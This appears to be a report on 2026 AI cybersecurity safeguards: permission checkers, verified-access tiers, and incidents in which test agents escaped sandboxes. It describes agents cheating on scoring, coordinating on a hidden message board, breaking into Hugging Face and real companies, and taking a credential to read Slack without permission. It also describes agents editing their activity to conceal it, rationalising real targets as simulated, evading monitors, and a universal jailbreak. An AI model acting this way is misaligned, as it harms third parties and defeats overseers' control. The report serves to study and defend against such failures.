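Authorized testing is hard to tell from intrusion partly because people leave limits unstated. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied the automatic checkers that approve or block actions in three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents did routine maintenance, such as deleting old files from a project. In one case, the user forgot to say whose files the agent could delete, the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved. Across 128 such tasks, the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions.

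Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. More powerful checking models didn't reliably help, since they didn't have the missing rules either. When Yang and colleagues added the rules to the requests, the checkers missed 8% to 26% of the recorded out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer legitimate actions. The agents then repeated all the tasks with the rules included and proposed no out-of-scope actions.

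This is close to a best case, because the added rules were the ones the researchers used to mark the answers. A penetration tester can't list every system in advance, since finding unknown systems is often part of the job, but the tester can state a default, such as stopping at any system that isn't on the list. That default would have protected the payroll system even if no one had thought of it.

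During long tasks, agents summarize their earlier work to save space, and a summary can leave out the fact that a claim of authorization was never verified. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) gave AI monitors 40 risky actions, each with a note claiming it was authorized. Llama 3.1 8B approved about 5% of the actions when the note also marked the claim as unverified, and 60% when Hu removed the mark but left the claim. Another small model, Qwen2.5 14B, went from 9% to 98%. Some of the other monitors approved most of the actions even with the mark in place.

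An agent's notes can accidentally lose the fact that a user's claim is unverified. When Hu had five models condense notes containing such claims for an agent's memory, they dropped this fact in between 36% and 90% of cases. An agent could record on Monday that a user says they have a retailer's permission to run a test, and by Thursday its notes could describe the test as authorized. Hu mostly tested small open-weight models, and stronger ones may make this error less often.

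Telling the monitors to reject unverified claims didn't reliably fix this. Some still approved risky actions, and others began refusing legitimate requests. Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as separate data, so that a summary can't drop it. On Thursday, the agent would then still have a record that nobody had called the retailer.

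## What does verified access allow, and to whom?

Even when a provider can't check whether a system's owner agreed to a test, it can check who is asking for help with the test and loosen its safeguards for users it verifies. A public model might refuse to give the retailer's tester a working exploit, but the tester could get one by sending the same request from a verified account.

Verification also lets a provider be stricter with unverified users. According to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's public models now block most cyber work, and defenders who need more access have to apply for it.

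### From judging requests to judging users

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber program on February 5, 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the program as "an identity and trust-based framework". Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and a few organizations got models that refused fewer requests.

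In April OpenAI began expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse fewer security tasks, for a smaller group of vetted users. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model.

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. On April 7 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos, an unreleased model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic wanted the members to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable models.

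Glasswing began with about 50 participants. In June Anthropic added 150 more, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic said at the time that it had not built the safeguards needed for a wider release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. In the meantime, it limited the risk by choosing who got access.

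Giving more people a model that finds flaws won't help much if nobody has time to repair them. Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, reports that the members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, based on a survey of some of them. Fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many they had fixed. In a separate dataset, Anthropic reported 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 had reached its public ledger and 202 were marked as fixed.

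Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. The program had a single level of access until October 6, when Anthropic combined it with Glasswing and divided the combined program into three tiers.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Each tier covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, including the current Mythos 5.2. The tiers differ in which safeguards Anthropic loosens.

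| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit for organizations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration tests, developing exploits, imitating real attackers | Organizations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
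| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations only | Up to 25 | None |

Anthropic expects most operators of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access. For example, a water company can analyze a virus found on its network without a model that will help it attack a pumping station.

The higher tiers require more evidence. Individuals applying for Defense Access need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house red team applying for Red Team Access also has to show that its employer has an established security program, for example with a recognized audit certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. The team must name its leader and prove its skills with professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

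A testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalog of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document from its client work.

Most of this evidence establishes competence and reputation rather than honesty, since a criminal can pass an exam in offensive security. But setting up a convincing firm is much more trouble than opening an ordinary account, because it takes at least a year and leaves a trail of names and documents.

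Anthropic also sets rules for how members protect their accounts. Defense Access requires a second login check, and software that uses the model must use API keys that expire within seven days. From December 15, 2026, the login check must also resist phishing, and members can no longer use long-lived keys. Organizations in the two higher tiers must attest that they run background checks, control the devices their staff use and restrict outgoing network connections.

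Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Organizations that already have an exemption can use the program without Anthropic storing their data, but only for internal work. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a planned alternative in which Anthropic would retain no data but would run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

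LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the program as a trade in which specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without the usual filters. A security firm may be uncomfortable with that monitoring, since its conversations with the model could describe unfixed flaws in a client's systems.

By default, members of a tier may use the program only on their own organization's systems or for independent bug-bounty research. The firm that tests the furniture retailer would need Red Team Access and then a separate approval for its testing service. Its own staff would have to operate the model and review the results before the retailer received them. Anthropic approves each service rather than each client, so this approval doesn't establish that the retailer agreed to a test.

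Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products that run a model in the background, if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept them for products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that misuse is most likely when a user has direct access, and much less likely when the user can receive only a specific result, such as a patch.

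Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access in depth and decide who gets it. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test critical systems and explain which of their work Red Team Access doesn't allow. Anthropic said in October that existing Glasswing members moved into the tier without new approval for current models.

Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry can join the program too, but they apply to Anthropic and link their cloud accounts.

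Todd reports that Anthropic compared the access tiers using CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated attacks with several stages. The public model's safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of 50, the same success rate as with no safeguards.

The first two tiers therefore differ in practice, at least on this benchmark. The result also means that, for the kinds of attack tested, Anthropic relies on applicant checks and monitoring to keep Red Team Access safe. Anyone who gets into that tier dishonestly can use the model's full ability to attack the benchmark's targets.

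### What moved from forbidden to conditional

In July, Anthropic planned to block high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 until it had better control over who could do it. The October program provides that control for Mythos, Fable's restricted counterpart.

| Activity | Fable 5's classifiers in July | Cyber Verification Program since October |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary penetration testing and exploit development | Block as high-risk dual use | Allowed with Red Team Access |
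| Security tests of industrial control systems and interbank networks | Block as high-risk dual use | Allowed with Specialized Access |
| Writing malware or hiding from security software | Block as prohibited | Not among the published examples of activities banned in every tier |
| Denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage | Block as prohibited | Banned in every tier |

The first two rows were a bigger change for Mythos than for Opus and Sonnet. In July, defenders could already apply to use Opus and Sonnet for high-risk dual-use work, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*. Under that version of the program, they couldn't unlock prohibited activities such as writing ransomware.

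It is less clear whether Anthropic still prohibits malware and evasion. It now allows Red Team members to develop offensive tools and imitate real attackers, who hide from security software. This suggests that some activities once prohibited are now allowed under certain conditions. But Anthropic's list of activities banned in every tier gives only examples, so a red team can't assume that an activity is allowed because the list omits it.

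The list also includes the mass destruction of data or devices, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. The ban on stated intent will catch only careless attackers, since others can leave their intent out. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* still applies in every tier, as do the company's safeguards for other subjects, such as biology.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

On August 10, 2026, OpenAI replaced its earlier arrangement with two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is meant for most defenders and covers work such as analyzing malware, reviewing code and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red covers advanced vulnerability research and authorized security testing.

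The tiers now open different models. In the table, "reduced refusals" means that OpenAI loosens its safeguards on a model for approved users.

| Model | No Daybreak access | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Usually standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
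| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

The second row includes "usually" because Blue users can get reduced refusals on those three models if their organization also has Red approval.

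Blue therefore makes no difference on OpenAI's newest general models. A defender with Blue who uses GPT-6.2 Astra has the same safeguards as everyone else. This affects individuals most, because they can apply only for Blue. When OpenAI launched the tiers in August, it said that both were open to approved individuals, but it now accepts Red applications only from organizations. Some individuals have Red as an exception. Anthropic also restricts individuals to its lowest tier, but that tier loosens the safeguards for defensive work on the company's strongest public and restricted models, including Mythos 5.2.

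Approval for Daybreak takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for particular people or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, the user then also has to turn on a switch, which is off by default. While it is off, OpenAI applies its standard safeguards.

Keeping the switch off by default is useful because a security engineer spends much of the day on work that needs no special access. If she asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet and the agent reads a malicious instruction in one of the cells, the standard safeguards can still limit the damage. The switch does not protect against a dishonest user, who will turn it on.

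Daybreak members may not pass their access to customers or build it into products they sell. OpenAI has a separate partner program for those uses. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* names Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the companies that can use the models in products and client work.

### What the 95% completion rate measures

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red because security researchers complained that its earlier cyber model still refused too often. OpenAI measured how often each model responded to requests for advanced offensive work, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

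| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The first two rows differ only slightly. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removes the separate safeguards around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model's own training still leads it to refuse highly dual-use requests. Blue can make a large difference to tasks the model doesn't refuse, such as analyzing a virus, but the test didn't measure that kind of work.

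This test measures willingness to answer. A model could score 100% by answering every request badly, so the results don't establish that GPT-5.6-Cyber is better at security work than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other tests gave mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits on one benchmark, but GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did best on a harder one under the standard limit on agent turns. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher on finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports.

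A high completion rate doesn't mean the model is safe either. The test measured whether the model responded, not whether it could tell an authorized tester from an impostor. If a thief sent the same requests from an approved account, a rate of 95% would mean the model responded to nearly all of them. OpenAI has to keep the thief out by other means, and its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the extra checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

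### What an identity check can't prove

The retailer's first tester would still be verified after her contract expired. Providers handle this mainly by holding her responsible. Anthropic requires in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and OpenAI requires Daybreak members to accept a policy against work without proper authorization. Both companies also monitor members' activity and can withdraw access.

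This may deter her, but it does little to protect the retailer during the test, because neither company says it contacts the target's owner before its model helps.

An attacker can also steal a verified account, which is worth more than an ordinary one because it unlocks more. OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys since September 1. Anthropic's limit on API keys addresses a problem the company has already seen, when an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day key would have cut that to a week at most, unless the attacker could steal its replacement too.

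A member might also lend an account to someone who failed the checks, or sell access to it, though both companies forbid this. Anthropic limits the two higher tiers to the team named in the application. If an organization exceeds its user limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its workspaces there lose access until it removes the extra users. This makes it harder to add an outsider unnoticed, but an approved employee could still type in a friend's requests.

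Insiders are a harder problem because they pass the checks honestly. One of the undergraduates in the Chinese-speaking group that attacked about 50 organizations had interned at a security company. Someone with that background could plausibly get a job on a verified red team. For the higher tiers, Anthropic requires background checks and small teams, but a background check can only find what someone has already done. Defense Access has neither requirement, which makes sense because its safeguards still block most offensive work.

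Monitoring is the main protection against an insider, and it depends on how much the provider can see. OpenAI warned in April that it might restrict its more permissive models for customers with zero data retention and for those who reach the models through another company's platform. In both cases, it may know less about the user and the purpose of the work. Anthropic therefore gives up some of this protection when it exempts customers from data retention, though the exemption applies only to organizations that already had one.

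### Who gets left out

Identity checks favor people with the right documents. A self-taught researcher may be better at finding flaws than a certified employee of a large bank, but can't apply on their own for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. OpenAI said in April that it didn't think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear, objective criteria. Its current criteria for Daybreak include an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion.

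Individuals, including bug bounty hunters, independent researchers and volunteers who maintain open-source software, can apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue. Anthropic also lets small testing firms qualify without a major accreditation. Applicants it rejects can reapply after seven days with better evidence.

Anthropic also offers help that doesn't require direct access to a model. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a free service that scans open-source projects for flaws, and a program that provides engineers and threat research to operators of critical infrastructure. It had already announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. These offers help a volunteer who needs a patch much more than a researcher who wants to study a new kind of attack and needs to work with the model itself.

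Foreign defenders face an extra difficulty because Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organization to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible for a model that can attack networks, but an honest applicant can fail to get access because of its government or customers.

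After the US export controls in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. Anthropic says that Glasswing's expansion reached more than fifteen countries, and that it is working with the US government to make more organizations eligible in the US and abroad. This gives the US government a say in who can test critical systems in other countries. For example, a power company elsewhere may have its own regulator's permission to test its grid and still need an American review before Claude will help with the most sensitive parts.

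## What if an agent goes beyond what it was authorized to do?

Checking who the user is doesn't help when an honest user's agent does something it wasn't authorized to do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, each disclosed that agents had attacked real systems during security tests. Nobody had told the agents to attack those systems, and the testers had permission for everything they meant to do.

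The tests measured how well models can hack, so the testers switched off many of the safeguards that ordinary customers get. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often agents overreach in everyday use, but better evidence of what a capable agent may do when stuck on a hard task with nothing to stop it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a secret. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but the agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages.

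Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat and began leaving messages for one another on the package server. They also found flaws in the server that gave them access to the internet.

Agents had first done this during training in May. One of OpenAI's teams noticed some of the messages and internet access late that month, but the leaders who dealt with a server outage in early July didn't realize how significant this activity was. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which happened to delete the messages, and restarted the tests. By July 8 the agents had a new message board.

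Two days later, an agent found login credentials exposed on the public internet for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and shared them with the other agents. Over the following days, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert led OpenAI to the agents on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

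About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. They attacked Hugging Face to look for information that would help them fool the program. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

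OpenAI describes the agents' search for solutions as a main cause of the incident, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were more focused on how the scoring worked. In both accounts, the agents used Hugging Face to try to cheat on a test.

Wijk and colleagues found that many agents knew they were out of scope but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group. One agent held back from running code on Hugging Face because its task didn't cover that. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization, which only Hugging Face could have given. A few agents refused to take part.

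The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the week of July 7 to 13. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts and could remove non-public information from their report, but they said they had noted anything important that it withheld. Their work is good evidence of how the agents behaved, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of its own response, which they didn't examine.

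OpenAI blames training and missing safeguards. The model most responsible had earned rewards for increasingly elaborate cheating during training, and it rarely gave up on a task. OpenAI had monitors that could read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but hadn't run them on these tests. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely.

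In response, OpenAI locked away the model, paused some training and further isolated its risky work from the internet. It now monitors all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also training models to recognize a broken task and stop, which addresses the original problem more directly than a stronger sandbox (isolated computing environment) would.

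### The break-ins by Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents. The company found a fourth in August, then searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another as serious.

All four happened in exercises built by the security company Irregular, in which Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open without either company knowing. Anthropic also hadn't specified which systems Claude could attack.

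| Claude model | What it reached | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, including several hundred rows of its data | Recognized that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a malicious package it had published, and a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
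| Unreleased research model | One company's web application | Eventually decided that the target was real, and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | Anthropic has studied this case less; the model had tried and failed to abort its task |

In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, mainly because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated. In September Anthropic said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

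Anthropic changed its mind after rerunning Mythos 5 from different points in the incident and editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the results of individual actions to new copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier conversation, and these copies were much more likely to recognize that the system was real.

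Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way so that they could carry on, and had been reckless about possible harm. It did not find that they had pursued any goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

In the same experiment, Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized it, so a clear written scope might have prevented that incident. The research model stopped its attack, but this is less reassuring than it seems because the model continued in most of the reruns.

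AISI's case differs because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

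When someone challenged the agent's code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Anthropic's finding that Claude hid nothing therefore applies to its own four incidents, not to everything Mythos 5 did that summer. AISI had also misconfigured some tasks, which made them seem impossible, but agents overreached even in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

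Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

### Do newer models stay within their scope?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. It planted a second flag as a decoy in nearby infrastructure that the agent had no permission to attack. Getting the decoy took enough effort that an agent was unlikely to do it by accident. A well-behaved agent would leave the decoy alone, however often it failed at its own task.

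OpenAI first reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoy in 56% of runs, and later gave the figure as 55.4%. GPT-6 Astra never did. The table includes three other tests from OpenAI's system card for Astra.

| Situation | Failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very hard hacking task with a decoy nearby | Attacking the decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| An automated reviewer has just blocked an action | Retrying it or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
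| A workplace system has denied access or given a warning | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A message board contains improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |

On September 9, six days after it released Astra, OpenAI added caveats to the decoy result. The test used only two planted services in one unusual kind of exercise, so a score of zero doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere. OpenAI had also run the test without the safeguards on its public models, so Sol's 55.4% isn't an estimate of how customers' agents behave.

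AISI's own test of Astra was less reassuring. It gave the model difficult simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other AI models simulated every response, so Astra couldn't reach real systems. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the written scope didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when AISI explicitly ruled out internet access.

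Adding one rule cut the failures by about 97%. But Astra had often considered scope before exceeding it, so the failures weren't simply oversights. It asked the user for permission 81% of the time, and 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, which don't amount to permission.

Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Transformer, an AI news publication, reported concerns that the model might be pretending to behave well to pass. AISI's result, however, may overstate the risk, since Astra may have attacked outside targets because it knew they were fake. But a model can also call a real target fake, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's incident.

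OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to agents. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior and Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is useful evidence, though it can't rule out that the models suspected a test without mentioning it.

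The flagged cases looked much more like ordinary work than the hacking exercises did. In one, a user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Without the user's permission, Astra took a credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

Anthropic has also tested newer models on a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. It found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also said that Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox during a separate outside test to read files it wasn't supposed to reach, which the company considered a minor incident. Pogorelec reported less sandbox-breaking in Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2.

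Progress hasn't been steady. Kobie (2026) reported in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* that OpenAI held back the next Astra model in September because it didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. A good result for one model doesn't carry over to its successor, so a provider has to repeat these tests for every release.

### How to hold an agent to its scope

#### Isolation

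A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, whatever the agent tries to do. The 2026 incidents show how sandboxes can fail. OpenAI's sandbox had unknown flaws in a service agents were allowed to use, Irregular's had an open connection that nobody had noticed, and AISI had itself opened a connection so that agents could download tools.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This can reveal flaws before the evaluation begins, but only those the model finds in that attempt.

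Isolation is also of limited use in a real penetration test. The furniture retailer's tester needs her agent to reach the live login service, so she can't fully isolate the agent, but she can block its access to everything else.

#### Written scope and permissions

Anthropic now asks testers to write down the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits, and to phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because it still applies if the agent finds an open connection. In Irregular's exercises, Claude had been told that it did not have internet access, so when it found an open connection, it had a reason to think that the internet was part of the simulation.

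Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that each task has a solution. This is a sensible precaution because, over the summer, agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for solutions outside the limits of the task.

An agent can still ignore a written rule, so it helps to turn the scope into permissions that software enforces. The retailer's tester could run her agent through a harness that connects only to the addresses in her contract. If the agent finds a password for the payroll system, which is outside the contract, it can't log in. But the harness can't stop the agent from causing harm through a permitted system, such as by deleting the retailer's customer accounts.

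#### Review before an action runs

OpenAI's Codex has a feature called auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands before they run outside the sandbox. If the second model classifies a command as unsafe, auto-review blocks it and instructs the agent not to try anything similar. The agent can therefore do routine work without a person approving every step.

OpenAI ran auto-review on some of the records from the Hugging Face incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Anthropic found that similar classifiers in Claude Code would have blocked two of its three main incidents.

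A reviewer can approve an action because it wasn't given the relevant limit, as Yang and colleagues found when users left limits unstated. It can also miss a harmful plan whose individual steps look normal. A badly configured reviewer may leave gaps, and Sol exploited such gaps in 0.3% of runs in OpenAI's test.

#### Monitors that halt a task

A monitor follows the whole task, often including the agent's reasoning, so it can detect a pattern that a check on one command would miss. OpenAI uses monitors on Astra that stop potentially unauthorized activity. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. When a developer uses Astra through the API, the task stops.

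Asking the user makes sense when an agent has overreached, because an honest user can say, for example, that they never wanted it to read certain Slack messages.

An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, and it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behavior.

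OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's, and that telling Astra about a monitor can shorten its reasoning. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers instructed it to. A monitor that also reads the agent's actions will still catch many destructive ones, but it may be unable to distinguish deliberate sabotage from an honest mistake.

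OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably favorable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting that kind of behavior, and the next incident may involve different behavior.

#### A person who can stop it

A person can stop an agent only if the warning reaches someone with the authority to act. The OpenAI team that noticed the message board in May had about six weeks' warning before the attack. AISI ended all its test runs within an hour of its alert on July 28, but the agents had begun their unsanctioned activity three days earlier.

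OpenAI now sends its most severe alerts directly to researchers and security engineers, who are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good default because they can act without first proving that something is wrong. But an agent that takes two actions a second could take 3,600 before the deadline. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut a task down automatically.

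### Who is answerable?

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards and that OpenAI endangered the public.

OpenAI's account from August, nearly three months before the suit, helps both sides. It helps California because OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have prompted a faster response. OpenAI also acknowledged that it already had monitors but hadn't used them on these tests. In OpenAI's favor, it had tested the sandbox, the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, and no person directed the attack.

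Much may depend on what OpenAI needed to foresee. It could hardly have predicted those particular flaws, but it is easier to argue that a company should expect trouble when it gives thousands of agents hacking tasks that may be impossible, especially after some of them have already got onto the internet.

At least it is clear that OpenAI was in charge, because it built the models, ran the agents and chose the safeguards. In ordinary use, different parties do these things. Suppose the retailer's tester uses an agent that a security firm built on a provider's model, and the agent enters the payroll system without authorization.

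The tester would be an obvious person to blame if she had not mentioned payroll in her instructions, or had seen the agent heading there and let it continue. If she had ruled payroll out and the firm's software was supposed to enforce her limits, the firm would bear more of the responsibility. The provider's responsibility would be greatest if its own tests had shown that the model often ignores such limits and it had not disclosed the results, since neither the tester nor the firm could have known.

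Providers' terms don't divide responsibility this way. Anthropic's rule that users are responsible for their agents lets it act against a careless customer, but doesn't determine what a court would decide about the payroll system. Criminal law is poorly suited to these cases, because the US computer crime statute punishes intentional access and the tester never intended to access the payroll system.

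After its own incidents, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", although Irregular had built the exercises. This is a promise about the fixes, not an admission of legal liability, but it is still more useful to the victims than an argument between the two companies would have been.

Victims also have to find out that they were affected. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three organizations in its July report, and neither had noticed the intrusion. They learned of it because Anthropic had kept the transcripts, searched them and contacted the organizations.

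## How well do the safeguards hold, and what do they cost defenders?

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to build a model that nobody can jailbreak. Tests of safeguards therefore measure how much work a jailbreak takes and how much an attacker gains from it. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works across a class of harmful requests. A narrow one might work for one task but fail on the next.

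A provider can make jailbreaks harder by blocking more requests, but many of the extra requests it blocks are for legitimate security work. This trade-off became a national dispute in June 2026, when the US government responded to a jailbreak with an order that took Anthropic's strongest public model offline for almost three weeks.

### What the tests found

According to Computer Weekly, AISI reported in December 2025 that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. But the experts still found some way past the safeguards on every system they tested.

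A few months later, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them, including in multi-step agent tasks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says the work took them six hours. OpenAI made a fix, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the fix worked.

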